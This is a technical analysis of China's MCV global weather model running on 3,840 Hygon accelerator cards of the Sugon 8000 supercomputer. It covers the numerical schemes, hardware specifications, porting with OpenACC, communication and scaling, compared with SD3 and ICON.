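Here $\rho$ is the density of the air, $\mathbf{v}$ the wind, $w$ its vertical part, $p$ the pressure and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The potential temperature $\theta$ is the temperature the air would have if it moved to a standard pressure without gaining or losing heat. The first two equations have the same form as the conservation law above, with $\nabla\cdot$ adding up the flux differences in all three directions. The right-hand side of the third is the upward push of the pressure minus the weight of the air. Two more equations describe the horizontal wind, and the gas law gives the pressure from $\rho\theta$.

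The two terms on the right are both large and almost cancel. If rounding or a crude formula leaves an error of one part in a thousand, the air gets a false acceleration of about 0.01 metres per second squared. After a minute, that would produce a vertical wind of 0.6 metres per second, whereas large-scale vertical winds are usually a few centimetres per second.

MCV reduces this problem by storing density and temperature as differences from a reference atmosphere at rest. *A well-balanced multi-moment constrained finite volume method for nonhydrostatic atmospheric models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also calculates the gravity term with the same kind of formula as the pressure term, so that the two cancel in the computation as they do in the exact equations. In one-dimensional tests, the reference atmosphere stayed at rest to within rounding error, even on a coarse grid. The paper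 includes a two-dimensional simulation of a rising bubble of warm air, but no global simulation.

The core solves for a whole column at once because the layers near the ground are thin. In a 9-second step, sound would pass through about 100 layers of 30 m each, which makes an *explicit* formula, one that calculates new values only from old ones, unstable. Suppose a pressure difference of 1 unit between two layers shrinks at a rate that would remove ten times the difference in one step. The explicit formula gives $1 - 10 = -9$, then 81, and the model soon crashes. An *implicit* formula applies the rate to the unknown new value instead. Solving $q = 1 - 10q$ gives 1/11, or about 0.09, a plausible value close to zero.

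MCV therefore steps explicitly in the horizontal and implicitly in the vertical. Each Runge–Kutta round calculates the horizontal fluxes from known values and then solves an equation for the fast vertical processes. The equation is non-linear, so the version that Li and colleagues describe uses Newton's method, which refines the solution over a few iterations and solves a set of linear equations in each. They also tested three implicit formulas at a Courant number of 100, as in the example with 30 m layers. Implicit formulas distort sound waves at such long steps, but this does little harm to a forecast.

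GRAPES also solves an implicit equation, but that equation covers the whole globe, while each of MCV's covers a single column. Each column lies entirely on one card, so the cards can solve these equations without communicating. Accelerator cards are well suited to solving many small, similar problems like these. The drawback is that sound waves travelling horizontally limit MCV to short time steps.

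The maximum time step depends on the version of MCV. Li and colleagues give a Courant limit of about 0.8 for a fourth-order scheme with three points per cell, compared with the 0.45 from Chen and colleagues. The higher limit is probably for motion in one direction, and the lower one for a grid where signals can travel in both horizontal directions at once.

### From a one-dimensional scheme to a forecast model

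Tao calls MCV's method independently developed, and CMA has led the work on the weather model, but the underlying mathematics has a more international history. Tang and colleagues trace their transport scheme to work by Yabe and Aoki in 1991, and to a 2001 version that stored edge values together with cell averages. Ii and Xiao published the MCV method in 2009. Feng Xiao, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, also co-wrote the CMA slides with Chungang Chen of Xi'an Jiaotong University and the first author, Li Xingliang, who is now a deputy director of CMA's modelling centre.

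By 2014 the group had published a two-dimensional non-hydrostatic model of a vertical slice through the atmosphere and the shallow-water model on the three grids. *A global nonhydrostatic dynamical core on cubed sphere* (2020) combined the two into a fourth-order global core. The core's results agreed well with reference solutions, but the tests involved large-scale motions in which vertical acceleration hardly matters. Harder tests, with stronger vertical motion and with moisture, were still under way.

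陶 writes that the forecasting system was complete by the end of the 2016–2020 five-year plan. This must have been an early version, because in September 2020 Li and colleagues still listed connecting the core to realistic parameterisations and evaluating its parallel speed as work in progress. They had run idealised cases, such as a two-dimensional thunderstorm with a simple rain formula and a 1,000-day climate simulation on a coarse grid with 41 levels. Neither tests whether a model can forecast the weather from real observations.

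In 2022, Chen and colleagues published a version of the model that uses the multi-moment method only in the horizontal. In the vertical, it uses simpler *finite differences*, which are the differences between values at neighbouring levels. According to 陶, the team achieved a result on scalability in 2023, and CMA and Sugon agreed in May 2025 to adapt MCV to Sugon's accelerator cards. 三北 reports that CMA wants to use the same model for both weather and climate, globally at kilometre scale and regionally at a spacing of hundreds of metres.

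The group is also still working on the grid. In *A multi-moment finite volume scheme for nonhydrostatic atmospheric dynamics*, Zhao, Chen and Li (2026) present a third-order scheme for cells shaped like hexagonal prisms, again with finite differences in the vertical. They expect it to extend easily to a global grid of hexagons but haven't yet built the global model.

### Which version ran, and what "5 km" means

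Neither 陶 nor 赵 gives the grid type, order of accuracy or set of parameterisations used in the September run. Li Xingliang told 陶 that the physical description had improved greatly along with the resolution, but 陶 doesn't list the changes. The cubed sphere is the most likely grid, since the group's published global cores use it and the hexagonal scheme isn't global yet. The 3,840 cards would also divide evenly into 640 per face, but this is weak evidence because 3,840 has many divisors. The vertical scheme is harder to guess. The 2022 core and the 2026 scheme both use finite differences in the vertical, so the group may be moving towards that method.

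The "5 km" is ambiguous too, because an MCV cell is twice as wide as the distance between its points. It could refer to either, and the two readings describe very different calculations on a cubed sphere:

| | 5 km between points | 5 km cells |
|---|---|---|
| Cells along a quarter of the equator | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Cells covering the globe | 6 million | 24 million |
| Columns of points | 24 million | 96 million |
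| Columns per card | 6,250 | 25,000 |
| Distance between points | 5 km | 2.5 km |
| Relative amount of computing | 1 | 8 |

The first reading is much more likely. Li and colleagues label their tests by the distance between points, and so do Chen and colleagues. The 2020 review describes one test by its number of cells, 24 by 24 on each face, which makes each cell 3.75° wide. The slides give the resolution of their climate simulation as 1.875°, half that width. 河南日报 also describes the 5 km as the grid spacing. If the points had been 2.5 km apart, CMA and Sugon would hardly have announced the larger number or presented a 3 km simulation as the next step.

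## The Sugon 8000 and its chips

Sugon released the Sugon 8000 and put it into service on 10 July 2026, according to Mao and Liang's *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成* (2026). Parts of it had been running for months. The Zhengzhou site began trial operation on 5 February with more than 30,000 cards and reached 60,000 on 14 April, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026).

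三北 wrote on 15 September that the machine had supported the MCV result "just over a month" after going online, which seems to contradict the date of 10 July, more than two months earlier. Most likely, the team finished the run in mid-August and announced it a month later. The launch can't have been in August, because the same article mentions a molecular simulation on the Sugon 8000 in July. The "just over a month" doesn't include the work of adapting the model. 陶 notes that Sugon was still developing the machine when it and CMA agreed on that work.

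### The parts of the machine

Sugon builds the machine, and Hygon, a separate listed company, designs its main chips. *海光&amp;曙光系超节点，HSL+IB 构建最全互连体系* (Chen and Li, 2026), a broker's report, describes the two as close partners. Hygon sells ordinary processors and accelerator cards, which it calls DCUs (deep computing units). The ordinary processors run the operating system, read files and assign work, while the cards do most of the arithmetic. *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Sugon 8000 uses Hygon chips but doesn't name the card model. *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes DCUs as similar to graphics processors and programmable through AMD's HIP interface.

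The cards exchange data over *scaleFabric*, a network that Sugon developed. *ScaleFabric* (Lockwood, 2026) describes it as an implementation of InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, running at 400 gigabits per second. It uses remote direct memory access, which lets one computer write straight into another's memory without interrupting the other's processor. *中国填补国产智算系统“关键空白”* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sugon designed the switch chips, network cards and software itself, and measured the result against Nvidia's network of the same speed.

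Yang Jie (2026) reports in *国产算力驶入十万卡时代* that messages have a delay of 0.9 microseconds and that one network can connect more than 110,000 cards. The card count is plausible because Sugon's switches have 80 ports each, and a standard three-layer network of such switches can connect up to 128,000 devices.

The storage system, *ParaStor*, spreads files over many servers so that thousands of cards can read and write at once. Bu, Sugon's chief engineer, told 陶 that the system uses flash memory throughout. The engineers' improvements raised MCV's output speed from less than 0.6 GB per second to 20 GB per second.

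The electronics sit in a clear liquid that boils at a low temperature. The vapour carries heat away from the chips, then condenses and runs back as liquid. Yang Jie reports a power usage effectiveness of 1.04, so cooling and other overheads add only 4% to the electricity that the computing equipment uses. Li Bin, a senior vice-president of Sugon, told the same reporter that the steady temperature also makes the parts more reliable. Reliability matters on a large machine because failures become more frequent as the number of parts grows. If each card failed once in five years on average, a group of 3,840 would have a failure about every 11 hours, and 100,000 cards would have one every 26 minutes.

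The size of Sugon's cabinets may explain why the weather run used 3,840 cards, an unusual number. In December 2025 Sugon showed a 640-card cabinet, which *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统* (Li 2025) describes as the building block of a 10,240-card cluster. Six such cabinets hold 3,840 cards, which would allow one cabinet for each face of MCV's cubed sphere. But it is unclear whether the Zhengzhou machine uses these cabinets, and the match could be a coincidence.

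Outside users reach the machine through the National Supercomputing Internet, an online platform for renting computing time and software from many centres. Yang Xue reports in *国产算力,撑起AI产业脊梁* that the platform had more than a million users by the end of 2025 and 1.03 million jobs on its busiest day. More than 20 provincial weather, environmental and marine organisations use it, according to 赵. The weather run therefore used a shared machine, and CMA would have to reserve cards in advance to produce a forecast on schedule.

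### Number formats

The Sugon 8000 can calculate in several number formats, from *FP64* to *INT8*. The number in each name is how many bits a value takes up. FP stands for floating point, in which a value consists of a sign, a fixed number of digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. INT8 stores only whole numbers.

| Format | Decimal digits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | about 16 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
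| FP32 (single precision) | about 7 | about 10³⁸ |
| FP16 (half precision) | about 3 | 65,504 |
| INT8 | whole numbers only | 127 |

Air pressure shows why a physical model needs many digits. Suppose the pressure at a point is 1,013 hectopascals and a storm is lowering it by 1 hectopascal per hour. In a time step of 9 seconds, it should fall by 0.0025 hectopascals. FP16 can only store values 0.5 apart in this range, so the computer rounds the result back to 1,013 at every step and the forecast pressure never falls. FP32 values are 0.00006 apart in this range, so the computer keeps the change, with a rounding error of up to about 1%. In FP64 the error is negligible. FP16 also can't store normal sea-level pressure in pascals, the standard unit, because that pressure is 101,325 pascals and the largest FP16 value is 65,504.

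A model can make better use of its digits by storing only differences from a reference value, as MCV does with density and temperature. Many models can then do some of their calculations in FP32. Liang and colleagues switched most of the compute-intensive variables in SD3, the TianJi model, from FP64 to FP32. They warn that using fewer digits can lead to calculations that never settle on an answer, values too large for the format, and false ripples from one grid point to the next. The accounts of the Zhengzhou run don't say which format MCV used.

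A neural network tolerates rounding much better. Each of its outputs is the sum of many products, and many of the small errors cancel. Its weights, the numbers it learns in training, are only estimates, and training can adjust them with the rounding already present. But training programs often keep a copy of the weights in FP32, because the corrections to them are tiny and would be rounded away in FP16, as the pressure change was.

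A chip has room for many more FP16 multipliers than FP64 ones, because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. FP16 values also take a quarter as much memory as FP64 values and a quarter of the time to move.

Some AI work cannot use the short formats. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training networks that predict the forces between atoms. These networks needed FP32 throughout the main calculation to keep the simulations run with them stable. The paper contrasts them with language models, which routinely use FP16 or FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format.

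Having all the formats in one machine lets weather forecasters use the long ones for the physical model and the short ones for neural networks. A network could correct a forecast, or replace one of the parameterisations, without copying hundreds of gigabytes to another computer. Li Bin says that Sugon abandoned the usual division into separate partitions for the two kinds of work. Sugon probably had a commercial reason as well, since few weather services could justify 100,000 cards for themselves, and AI customers can use the same ones.

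### The card's specification

The launch reports don't give the card's specification. The most detailed published figures come from papers about a machine with no public name. Liang and colleagues, who ran SD3 on it, call it China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, or CNIS. Each node, or individual computer in the cluster, has two 64-core processors and eight accelerator cards. Each card has 64 GB of memory, which it can read or write at 1.8 terabytes per second, and a peak speed of 32.7 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) in FP64. Zhou and colleagues, who used the same machine, add peaks of 65.5 teraflops in FP32 and 470 in FP16. *TokaGLINT* (2026), on simulating the plasma in fusion reactors, gives matching figures for "China's latest heterogeneous supercomputer".

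CNIS is probably the Sugon 8000 at an earlier stage of construction. Its cards, like Hygon's, use software compatible with AMD's. Both machines have an InfiniBand-like network of Chinese design with 400-gigabit links. The size also fits, since Zhou and colleagues describe 5,632 nodes, or 45,056 cards, in April 2026, and the Zhengzhou site grew from about 30,000 cards to 60,000 between February and mid-April. One of Zhou's co-authors, Jingde Bu, has the same name as Sugon's chief engineer.

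None of these papers explicitly identifies CNIS as the Sugon 8000, though, and Hygon could have supplied the same card to another large cluster. If so, the card's figures would still apply to the weather run. The bigger risk is that the Sugon 8000 has a different card.

If the identification is correct, the 3,840 cards in the MCV run filled 480 nodes and had a combined FP64 peak of about 126 petaflops. All 100,000 cards would have a peak of about 3.3 exaflops. Two such forecasts a day, each taking an hour, would use about 0.3% of the machine's daily capacity.

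The forecast needed 3,840 cards for speed rather than memory. With 91 levels, one variable for the whole globe takes about 17.5 GB in FP64, so 28 cards with 64 GB each could hold a hundred variables. Spreading the work over all 3,840 leaves most of each card's memory empty but gives each card much less to calculate.

The network also looks fast enough on paper. Each node has four 400-gigabit links, which gives each card 25 GB per second. The border each card swaps with its neighbours, estimated earlier at 630 columns, is less than half a megabyte per variable. At that speed, sending ten variables takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and the exchanges are roughly 12 milliseconds apart. Any serious delay must therefore come from preparing the messages or waiting for slower cards.

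The 480 nodes also contain 61,440 ordinary processor cores. If Jiang's 100,000 units were cores and would need two hours, these cores alone could finish the forecast in about three and a quarter hours. Adding eight cards to each node would then have made it only a little over three times as fast. The hardware should allow a much larger gain, because the eight cards in each node have a combined memory bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes per second, compared with about 0.8 for the node's processors. Jiang's estimate is rough, and splitting the work so finely reduces efficiency, but the model can probably still run a good deal faster on these cards.

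### Comparison with AMD and Nvidia

Liang and colleagues compare the card with AMD's MI250X and Nvidia's GH200, the chips used in two other record runs of global models. The MI250X came out in 2021, and the GH200, which combines an accelerator with a processor, came out in 2023.

| | Card in CNIS | AMD MI250X | Nvidia GH200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 peak (teraflops) | 32.7 | 47.9 | 34 |
| FP32 peak (teraflops) | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67 |
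| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Link to the ordinary processor (GB per second) | 64 | 72 | 900 |

The Chinese card nearly matches the GH200 in arithmetic speed, but its memory is less than half as fast, and memory speed usually matters more for a weather model. The card would have to do about 145 calculations with every number it reads from memory to reach its FP64 peak. MCV's formula for the middle point of a cell takes five operations on four numbers. A program can keep some values on the chip and reuse them, but it will still spend much of its time waiting for memory. MCV is therefore very unlikely to have come near the maximum of 126 petaflops.

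Hygon's newer card is more than four times as fast as the Hygon cards in ORISE, an older Chinese supercomputer, and has four times the memory. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) describes ORISE as having 28,344 cards of 16 GB each and a total peak of 200 petaflops, or about 7 teraflops per card. The part of the Sugon 8000 that ran the forecast has over 60% of ORISE's total peak performance.

### What "domestically produced" covers

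Chinese reports call the machine "entirely domestic". Mao and Liang write more specifically that its chips, computing system, storage and network use domestic designs, which leaves open who manufactured the chips and with what equipment. Li Bin counts six Chinese chips in the system but doesn't name a factory. The origin of the cards' memory is also unclear, and until recently nearly all memory of this type came from two South Korean companies and one American one. Chik writes in *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in 2 months* that the cluster uses no US chips, which is a narrower claim than having no foreign technology.

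Some of the technology is based on American designs. Hygon's first server processors used a design that AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016. The cards' software follows AMD's programming interface, which closely resembles Nvidia's. The resemblance makes it easier to move programs to the cards, but Fan and colleagues still had to rewrite the core of a plasma simulation because the Python tool it relied on no longer supported AMD-style cards.

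US export restrictions explain much of the emphasis on domestic parts. In June 2019 the US Commerce Department added Sugon, Hygon and two of Hygon's affiliates to its Entity List, citing Sugon's military customers among other things. American companies have since needed a licence to supply them, which the department refuses by default. In October 2022 it extended the restrictions on these companies to many chips made outside the United States with American tools or software. Listings don't expire, so the restrictions presumably still applied when the Sugon 8000 opened.

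The 2022 rule makes it important where Hygon's chips are manufactured. Most advanced chip plants outside China use American equipment and cannot simply take an order from Hygon. A Chinese plant could, but China's access to the most advanced manufacturing equipment is also restricted. The weather run shows that Sugon could obtain and connect the cards, but not how many more Hygon can have made, or at what cost.

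### Fitness for training large AI models

The MCV run is good evidence that thousands of these cards can work together on a demanding calculation for an hour. It is much weaker evidence that they are good at training large AI models, because training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices in FP16 or FP8, on circuits that a physical model hardly uses. The card's speed in FP16 is 470 teraflops, about half what Nvidia lists for the GH200, although the two are nearly equal in FP64.

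In a weather model, a card mostly swaps data with the few cards that hold neighbouring patches of the globe. But in training, all the cards have to combine their corrections to the network's weights, usually after every step, and each may have to send far more data. A training run can also last for months, so it has to keep going through many card failures, whereas an hour-long forecast on 3,840 cards might well finish without one.

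The tests by Zhou and colleagues are more relevant. On about 45,000 cards, their largest network reached 35.5% of the machine's FP32 peak, a respectable share for so many cards. With the total work fixed, training was 4.3 times faster on the whole machine than on an eighth of it, compared with an ideal speedup of eight times. But these were speed tests of 1,000 steps, and the team fully trained only the smallest of its three networks. FP32 results also don't show how well the cards would handle a language model in FP16.

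At the July launch, Li Bin said that Chinese AI companies had completed the pretraining of large models, the long first stage of training, on roughly 10,000 of the machine's cards. He acknowledged that no large model had yet run on 100,000 and that engineering problems would make it hard to gain much performance from the extra cards.

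## Running the model on 3,840 accelerator cards

MCV already ran on ordinary processors when CMA and Sugon set out in 2025 to port it to a different kind of machine. Jiang told 陶 that a port has to calculate correctly before it is made fast. According to 证券时报, Jiang said the main difficulties were managing the cards' memory, communication between the cards, and some technical innovations that the article doesn't explain.

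CMA and Sugon have released few details, but two other ports are well documented. One is ICON, a German-Swiss model, which Lapillonne, Hupp and colleagues (2026) adapted for the Swiss weather service and describe in *Operational numerical weather prediction with ICON on GPUs (version 2024.10)*. The other is SD3, the TianJi model. The technology outlet 智东西 (2026) reports in *中国异构计算何以“顶天立地”？* that SD3's 1.5 km run, a finalist for the Gordon Bell climate modelling prize, took place on the Sugon 8000. The machine that the SD3 paper calls only CNIS is therefore the Sugon 8000, and the card figures given for it very probably apply to the MCV run as well.

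### Moving the whole model

The team moved the dynamical core, the parameterisations and the interpolation to the cards, according to 三北. Moving only the slowest part would have taken less work, but the model would then have spent too much time copying data between the cards and the node's ordinary processors. The link between them carries 64 GB per second, about a twenty-eighth of the speed at which each card reads its own memory.

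If the parameterisations had stayed on the ordinary processors, each card would have had to copy its data out and back at every time step. A card with 5,300 columns, 91 levels and a hundred variables holds about 390 MB in double precision, which takes 6 milliseconds to copy each way. With the 9-second time step estimated earlier, the forecast has 96,000 steps, so the copying alone would take 19 minutes of the hour.

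Lapillonne and colleagues found the same problem in ICON, where copying all the variables to the card took about as long as calculating a full time step on it. They therefore moved almost everything that runs during the forecast to the cards. The ordinary processors prepare the starting state, and the program copies it to the cards once. After that, data comes back only for occasional jobs such as writing output.

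The dynamical core runs efficiently on the cards because it repeats the same short calculation at every point. The parameterisations are harder to run efficiently. Most treat each column separately, so a card can work on thousands of columns at once without any exchange between them. But rain falls from one layer into the next, so its formulas must go through the layers in order. A card with 5,300 columns then has only 5,300 independent jobs, although it can handle tens of thousands. Cards also execute the same instruction for several dozen jobs together, so if one column contains a thunderstorm, the clear columns in its group have to wait while the card calculates the storm.

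The team had to move interpolation to the cards because the values it uses are already there. It involves little arithmetic, so it would hardly justify the effort on its own. 三北 doesn't specify which interpolation the team adapted. A model on a cubed sphere needs interpolation along the edges of the cube's faces, and again to convert the results to an ordinary map grid.

### One program for both kinds of processor

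The team used *OpenACC*, a set of instructions to the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. A group of companies including Nvidia and Cray developed it in 2011, according to *The PLUTO Code on GPUs* (2025), which describes the port of an astrophysics program. The programmer leaves the existing code in place and adds a line, called a *directive*, above each loop that the card should run. In Fortran, the language of most weather models, a simple case looks like this:

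```fortran
!$acc parallel loop
do i = 1, n
  q_new(i) = q(i) + dt * rate(i)
end do
```

The loop calculates a new value at each of `n` points. A compiler for ordinary processors treats the first line as a comment and produces a program that goes through the points as before. A compiler for accelerator cards uses that line to spread the points over the card. 三北 describes the result for MCV as one code that runs in two ways.

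ICON gives an idea of the work involved. Its developers added 21,000 directives to about 1.2 million lines of Fortran, or one for every 57 lines. The part that weather services use for daily forecasting has 13,000 directives in 660,000 lines.

The programmer also has to specify which data stay on the card. Kang, Giraldo and Camp (2025) did this explicitly when they ported a regional atmosphere model for *A GPU-accelerated simulation of rapid intensification of a tropical cyclone with observed heating*. Their program sets up the simulation on ordinary processors, copies all the data to the cards, runs the simulation there, and copies the state back to save results. Compilers can manage the copying automatically, but this requires either code changes or very recent hardware and software.

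A directive doesn't guarantee good speed either. In one part of ICON, the time for a group of loops fell from 19 to 2.5 milliseconds when the developers used a different directive, which divides the points into small blocks. The best block size depends on the card. The developers also had to work around compiler faults, for example by avoiding certain calls from one routine to another. Sugon's cards also need a compiler that handles OpenACC, and similar problems may have taken up a good part of the roughly 15 months between the agreement with CMA and the run.

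### Why memory limits the speed

The formula for the middle point of an MCV cell uses five operations on four numbers. In double precision, reading the four numbers and storing the result moves 40 bytes between the card and its memory. For the roughly 480,000 boxes on one card, that is 19 MB, which takes 11 microseconds to move at 1.8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic would take less than 0.1 microseconds at the card's peak speed, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

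Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, explain the same limit in ICON. The calculation for each value is simple, but the values depend strongly on one another, so the program fetches a lot of data for very little arithmetic. Training a language model involves much more arithmetic for each number fetched, because multiplying large matrices uses each number many times once it is on the chip.

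The most useful changes to a weather code often reduce memory traffic. One main way is to store values in FP32 instead of FP64, which halves the bytes. The other is to combine several calculations in one *kernel*, a piece of code that the card starts once and runs on many points. If one kernel calculates the slopes at the cell edges and a second uses them to calculate the rates of change, the first has to write the slopes to memory and the second has to read them back. A combined kernel can keep the slopes on the chip.

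Using fewer, larger kernels also reduces the time spent starting them. Starting a kernel typically takes several microseconds, which is a lot when the kernel runs for only 11. Lapillonne and colleagues found that ICON generally ran faster with its loops merged into larger kernels, even though merging sometimes reduced the number of points the card could handle at once. Klocke and colleagues used a land component with a very large number of tiny kernels. They recorded the whole sequence so that the card could replay it with almost no delay between kernels, which made the land and vegetation calculations eight to ten times faster.

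三北 reports that the MCV team tuned its kernels for Sugon's cards but gives no examples. Liang and colleagues describe such tuning in SD3. They wrote constants directly into the instructions to save scarce on-chip storage. They also used low-level instructions to pass values between neighbouring calculations instead of calculating them twice. These and other improvements made the three-dimensional kernels 16% faster on average and 26% faster at best.

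### A reserved pool of memory

Both MCV and SD3 use a *memory pool*, a large block of memory that the model reserves at the start and its routines share and reuse. A weather model constantly needs temporary space for intermediate results, and allocating new space on the card each time is slow. It can also break up the free memory. If 10 GB is free in two separate pieces of 5 GB, a request for 6 GB fails and the forecast crashes.

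Liang and colleagues needed the pool most for radiation, the calculation of how sunlight and heat pass through the air. A radiation scheme treats many wavelengths separately, about 300 in ICON. Storing one temporary value per wavelength in each of MCV's 480,000 boxes would take 1.2 GB, and a scheme needs many such values. SD3 therefore divides its columns into blocks and calculates radiation for one block at a time, reusing the same memory. Smaller blocks save memory but give the card less to do at once. ICON does something similar, and also calculates radiation on a grid with about a quarter as many points.

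MCV had plenty of free memory on each card, so its pool probably helped mainly by making steps faster and crashes less likely.

### Exchanging the edges

Each card's square patch has 5,300 columns and is about 73 columns wide. The card stores its neighbours' border values in the *halo*, a strip around the patch.

In a halo exchange, each card first gathers its edge values, which are scattered through its memory, into one continuous block. It sends a block to each neighbour, receives theirs and copies the contents into its halo. Then it can calculate the next round.

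A border one column deep around a 73-by-73 patch has about 290 columns, or roughly 5% of the patch. MCV's cells span two grid intervals, so a border one cell deep is about twice as large, which gives the tenth estimated earlier. For a square patch of $N$ columns, the share for a one-column border is about

$$\frac{4\sqrt{N}}{N} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With four times as many cards, each patch has a quarter as many columns and the share doubles:

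| Cards | Columns per card | Patch width (columns) | Border as share of patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 | 21,000 | 146 | 2.7% |
| 3,840 | 5,300 | 73 | 5.5% |
| 15,360 | 1,330 | 36 | 11% |
| 61,440 | 330 | 18 | 22% |

The amount of data is still small for the Sugon 8000's network. Other overheads matter more, and most don't shrink with the patch. Every message has a minimum delay, and each card has to start extra kernels to gather and unpack the values. It also has to wait for its neighbours. If one patch contains a lot of thunderstorms and takes longer to compute, the cards around it wait, and then the cards around those.

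A program can hide some of this delay by calculating the border columns first, sending them, and working on the interior while the messages travel. SD3 does this where possible, but a smaller patch leaves it less interior work to do while it waits.

Speed also depends on the route data take between cards. Conventionally, data go from the card to the memory of the node's ordinary processors, across the network to another node's memory, and from there to the other card. The network can also move data directly from card to card, which made SD3 19% faster on 24,576 cards, cutting the time for one simulated day from about 500 seconds to 420. Jacob and Alexeev (2023), in *ICON-GPU for Numerical Weather Prediction*, reported a larger gain for ICON on Nvidia cards, between 1.3 and 1.6 times. 三北 mentions tuned communication between cards for MCV, and direct messages would be an obvious part of that.

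### What SD3 gained from more cards

SD3 is the best available guide to how a physical model runs on the Sugon 8000. TianJi began with FV3, the American core from the 2015 comparison, and translated its calculations from Fortran into CUDA C, a version of C for Nvidia's cards. The translated code covers the dynamical core, turbulence near the ground, radiation, the land surface and a simple ocean. Only the start-up and file-handling code is still in Fortran.

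The developers also moved fast processes such as clouds and convection into the dynamical core, so the card can use a value for both the air motion and the clouds while that value is still on the chip. Modellers call SD3's combination of FP32 and FP64 *mixed precision*.

Increasing the number of cards eightfold, from 3,072 to 24,576, made the model roughly three times as fast, raising its speed from 66.7 to 205.7 simulated days per day of computing. The *parallel efficiency*, the actual gain divided by the ideal one, was 38.5%. The times include the parameterisations but not the start-up.

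One simulated day took 1,295 seconds on the smaller number of cards and 420 on the larger. A simple way to interpret this is to divide the time into a part that shrinks in proportion to the number of cards and a part that stays the same:

$$A + B = 1295, \qquad \frac{A}{8} + B = 420$$

The solution is $A = 1000$ and $B = 295$ seconds. On 24,576 cards, about 70% of the time went on things that extra cards couldn't speed up, such as message delays and kernel starts. Doubling the cards again would make the model only about 17% faster. The real running time doesn't divide this neatly, but the estimate shows that SD3 was close to its scaling limit.

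The 12 km grid scaled a little better. From 48 to 384 cards, the speed rose from 375.5 to 1,492.2 simulated days per day, an efficiency of 49.7%. The patches were the same size in both tests, with 73,728 columns per card at the smallest card count and 9,216 at the largest. The lower efficiency at 1.5 km therefore probably comes from the much larger number of cards, and partly from the different time steps.

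MCV had 5,300 to 6,250 columns on each card, fewer than SD3 had at the end of its tests. MCV does more arithmetic per point than many models, so it may lose less efficiency on small patches. But adding cards would probably have made it little faster, which may be why CMA and Sugon used only 4% of the machine. For a 3 km grid, they could use about 10,700 cards with patches of the same size. Each step would take about as long, but the forecast would need 1.67 times as many steps, so a ten-day forecast that takes an hour at 5 km would take about an hour and 40 minutes.

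Small patches may also explain why MCV gains so little from each card. Lapillonne and colleagues found that, after tuning and with mixed precision, one accelerator ran ICON 5.5 times as fast as one ordinary processor. By Jiang's rough estimate, one of MCV's cards does the work of less than one 64-core processor. 智东西 reports that a quantum chemistry program on the Sugon 8000 ran just over three times as fast on nodes with cards as on nodes without them, which is close to the gain estimated for MCV in the previous section.

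### Rewriting the code or adding directives

Liang and colleagues argue against using directives to port a model like SD3. In their view, directives make a port quick but leave the old algorithms and data layout in place, so the cards spend their time waiting for memory. Older Fortran models arrange their data for ordinary processors, and adding a directive above a loop doesn't change that.

Measurements within a single model suggest a smaller advantage. ICON's developers have rewritten its dynamical core in a Python-based language that software translates into code for the cards. According to *Integrating a Python Dynamical core into ICON* (2026), the new core is 20–30% faster than the OpenACC version, and one smaller part is up to 50% faster. But the core takes only about half the running time, so the whole simulation speeds up by 10–15%. A full rewrite might gain more, especially if it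 lets the developers combine the core with the parameterisations, as in SD3. Liang and colleagues didn't compare SD3 with an OpenACC version, so it is hard to know how much of its speed comes from the rewrite.

A rewrite has other drawbacks. Kang and colleagues point out that an earlier port of their model required a separate branch of code in another language. Scientists who improve a cloud formula then have to change it twice, or leave the second version to specialists. Lapillonne and colleagues chose OpenACC mainly because the other ICON developers were more likely to accept it into the shared code. They also doubted that a full rewrite would be ready before the Swiss service's computer reached the end of its life.

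A rewrite doesn't have to tie a model to one manufacturer, though. SD3 keeps all the differences between Nvidia's and AMD's software in a single file, and the developers switch between the two with one setting. OpenACC isn't perfectly portable either. ICON has about ten places with separate code for the two types of processor, and its block sizes suit Nvidia's cards.

For MCV, directives look like the better choice for now. CMA still has ordinary processors, and its scientists are still changing the model's grid and vertical scheme. The team also required both types of processor to give the same results, which is easier to check with a single code. If the design stops changing and CMA wants to run MCV every day at 3 km, rewriting only the dynamical core might bring most of the available gain.

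### Writing out the forecast

The model now writes 200 GB in ten seconds instead of six minutes. If its grid has 24 million columns and 91 levels, as is likely, 200 GB would hold about 11 three-dimensional variables in FP64 or 23 in FP32, which is roughly one complete snapshot of the atmosphere. SD3's restart file, which contains all the data needed to resume an interrupted run, takes 1.5 TB at 1.5 km and would take about 160 GB if scaled down to 24 million columns.

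So the model almost certainly writes 200 GB many times during a forecast. 陶 also writes that it has to do so every ten seconds, but ten seconds is much more likely to be the time that each write takes. Writing every ten seconds would produce 360 snapshots in an hour, one for every 40 minutes of simulated weather, with a total size of 72 TB. At 20 GB per second, the storage would be writing continuously.

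If the cards have to wait during each write, the pauses add up as follows:

| Interval between snapshots | Snapshots in ten days | Total at 6 minutes each | Total at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 10 | 1 hour | under 2 minutes |
| 6 hours | 40 | 4 hours | 7 minutes |
| 3 hours | 80 | 8 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 hour | 240 | 24 hours | 40 minutes |

Saving even one snapshot per simulated day would have taken up the whole hour at the old speed. With the faster writing, saving one every simulated hour would still leave only 20 minutes for the calculation, so a forecasting service that needed hourly snapshots would have to save fewer variables or write the data while the cards continue calculating.

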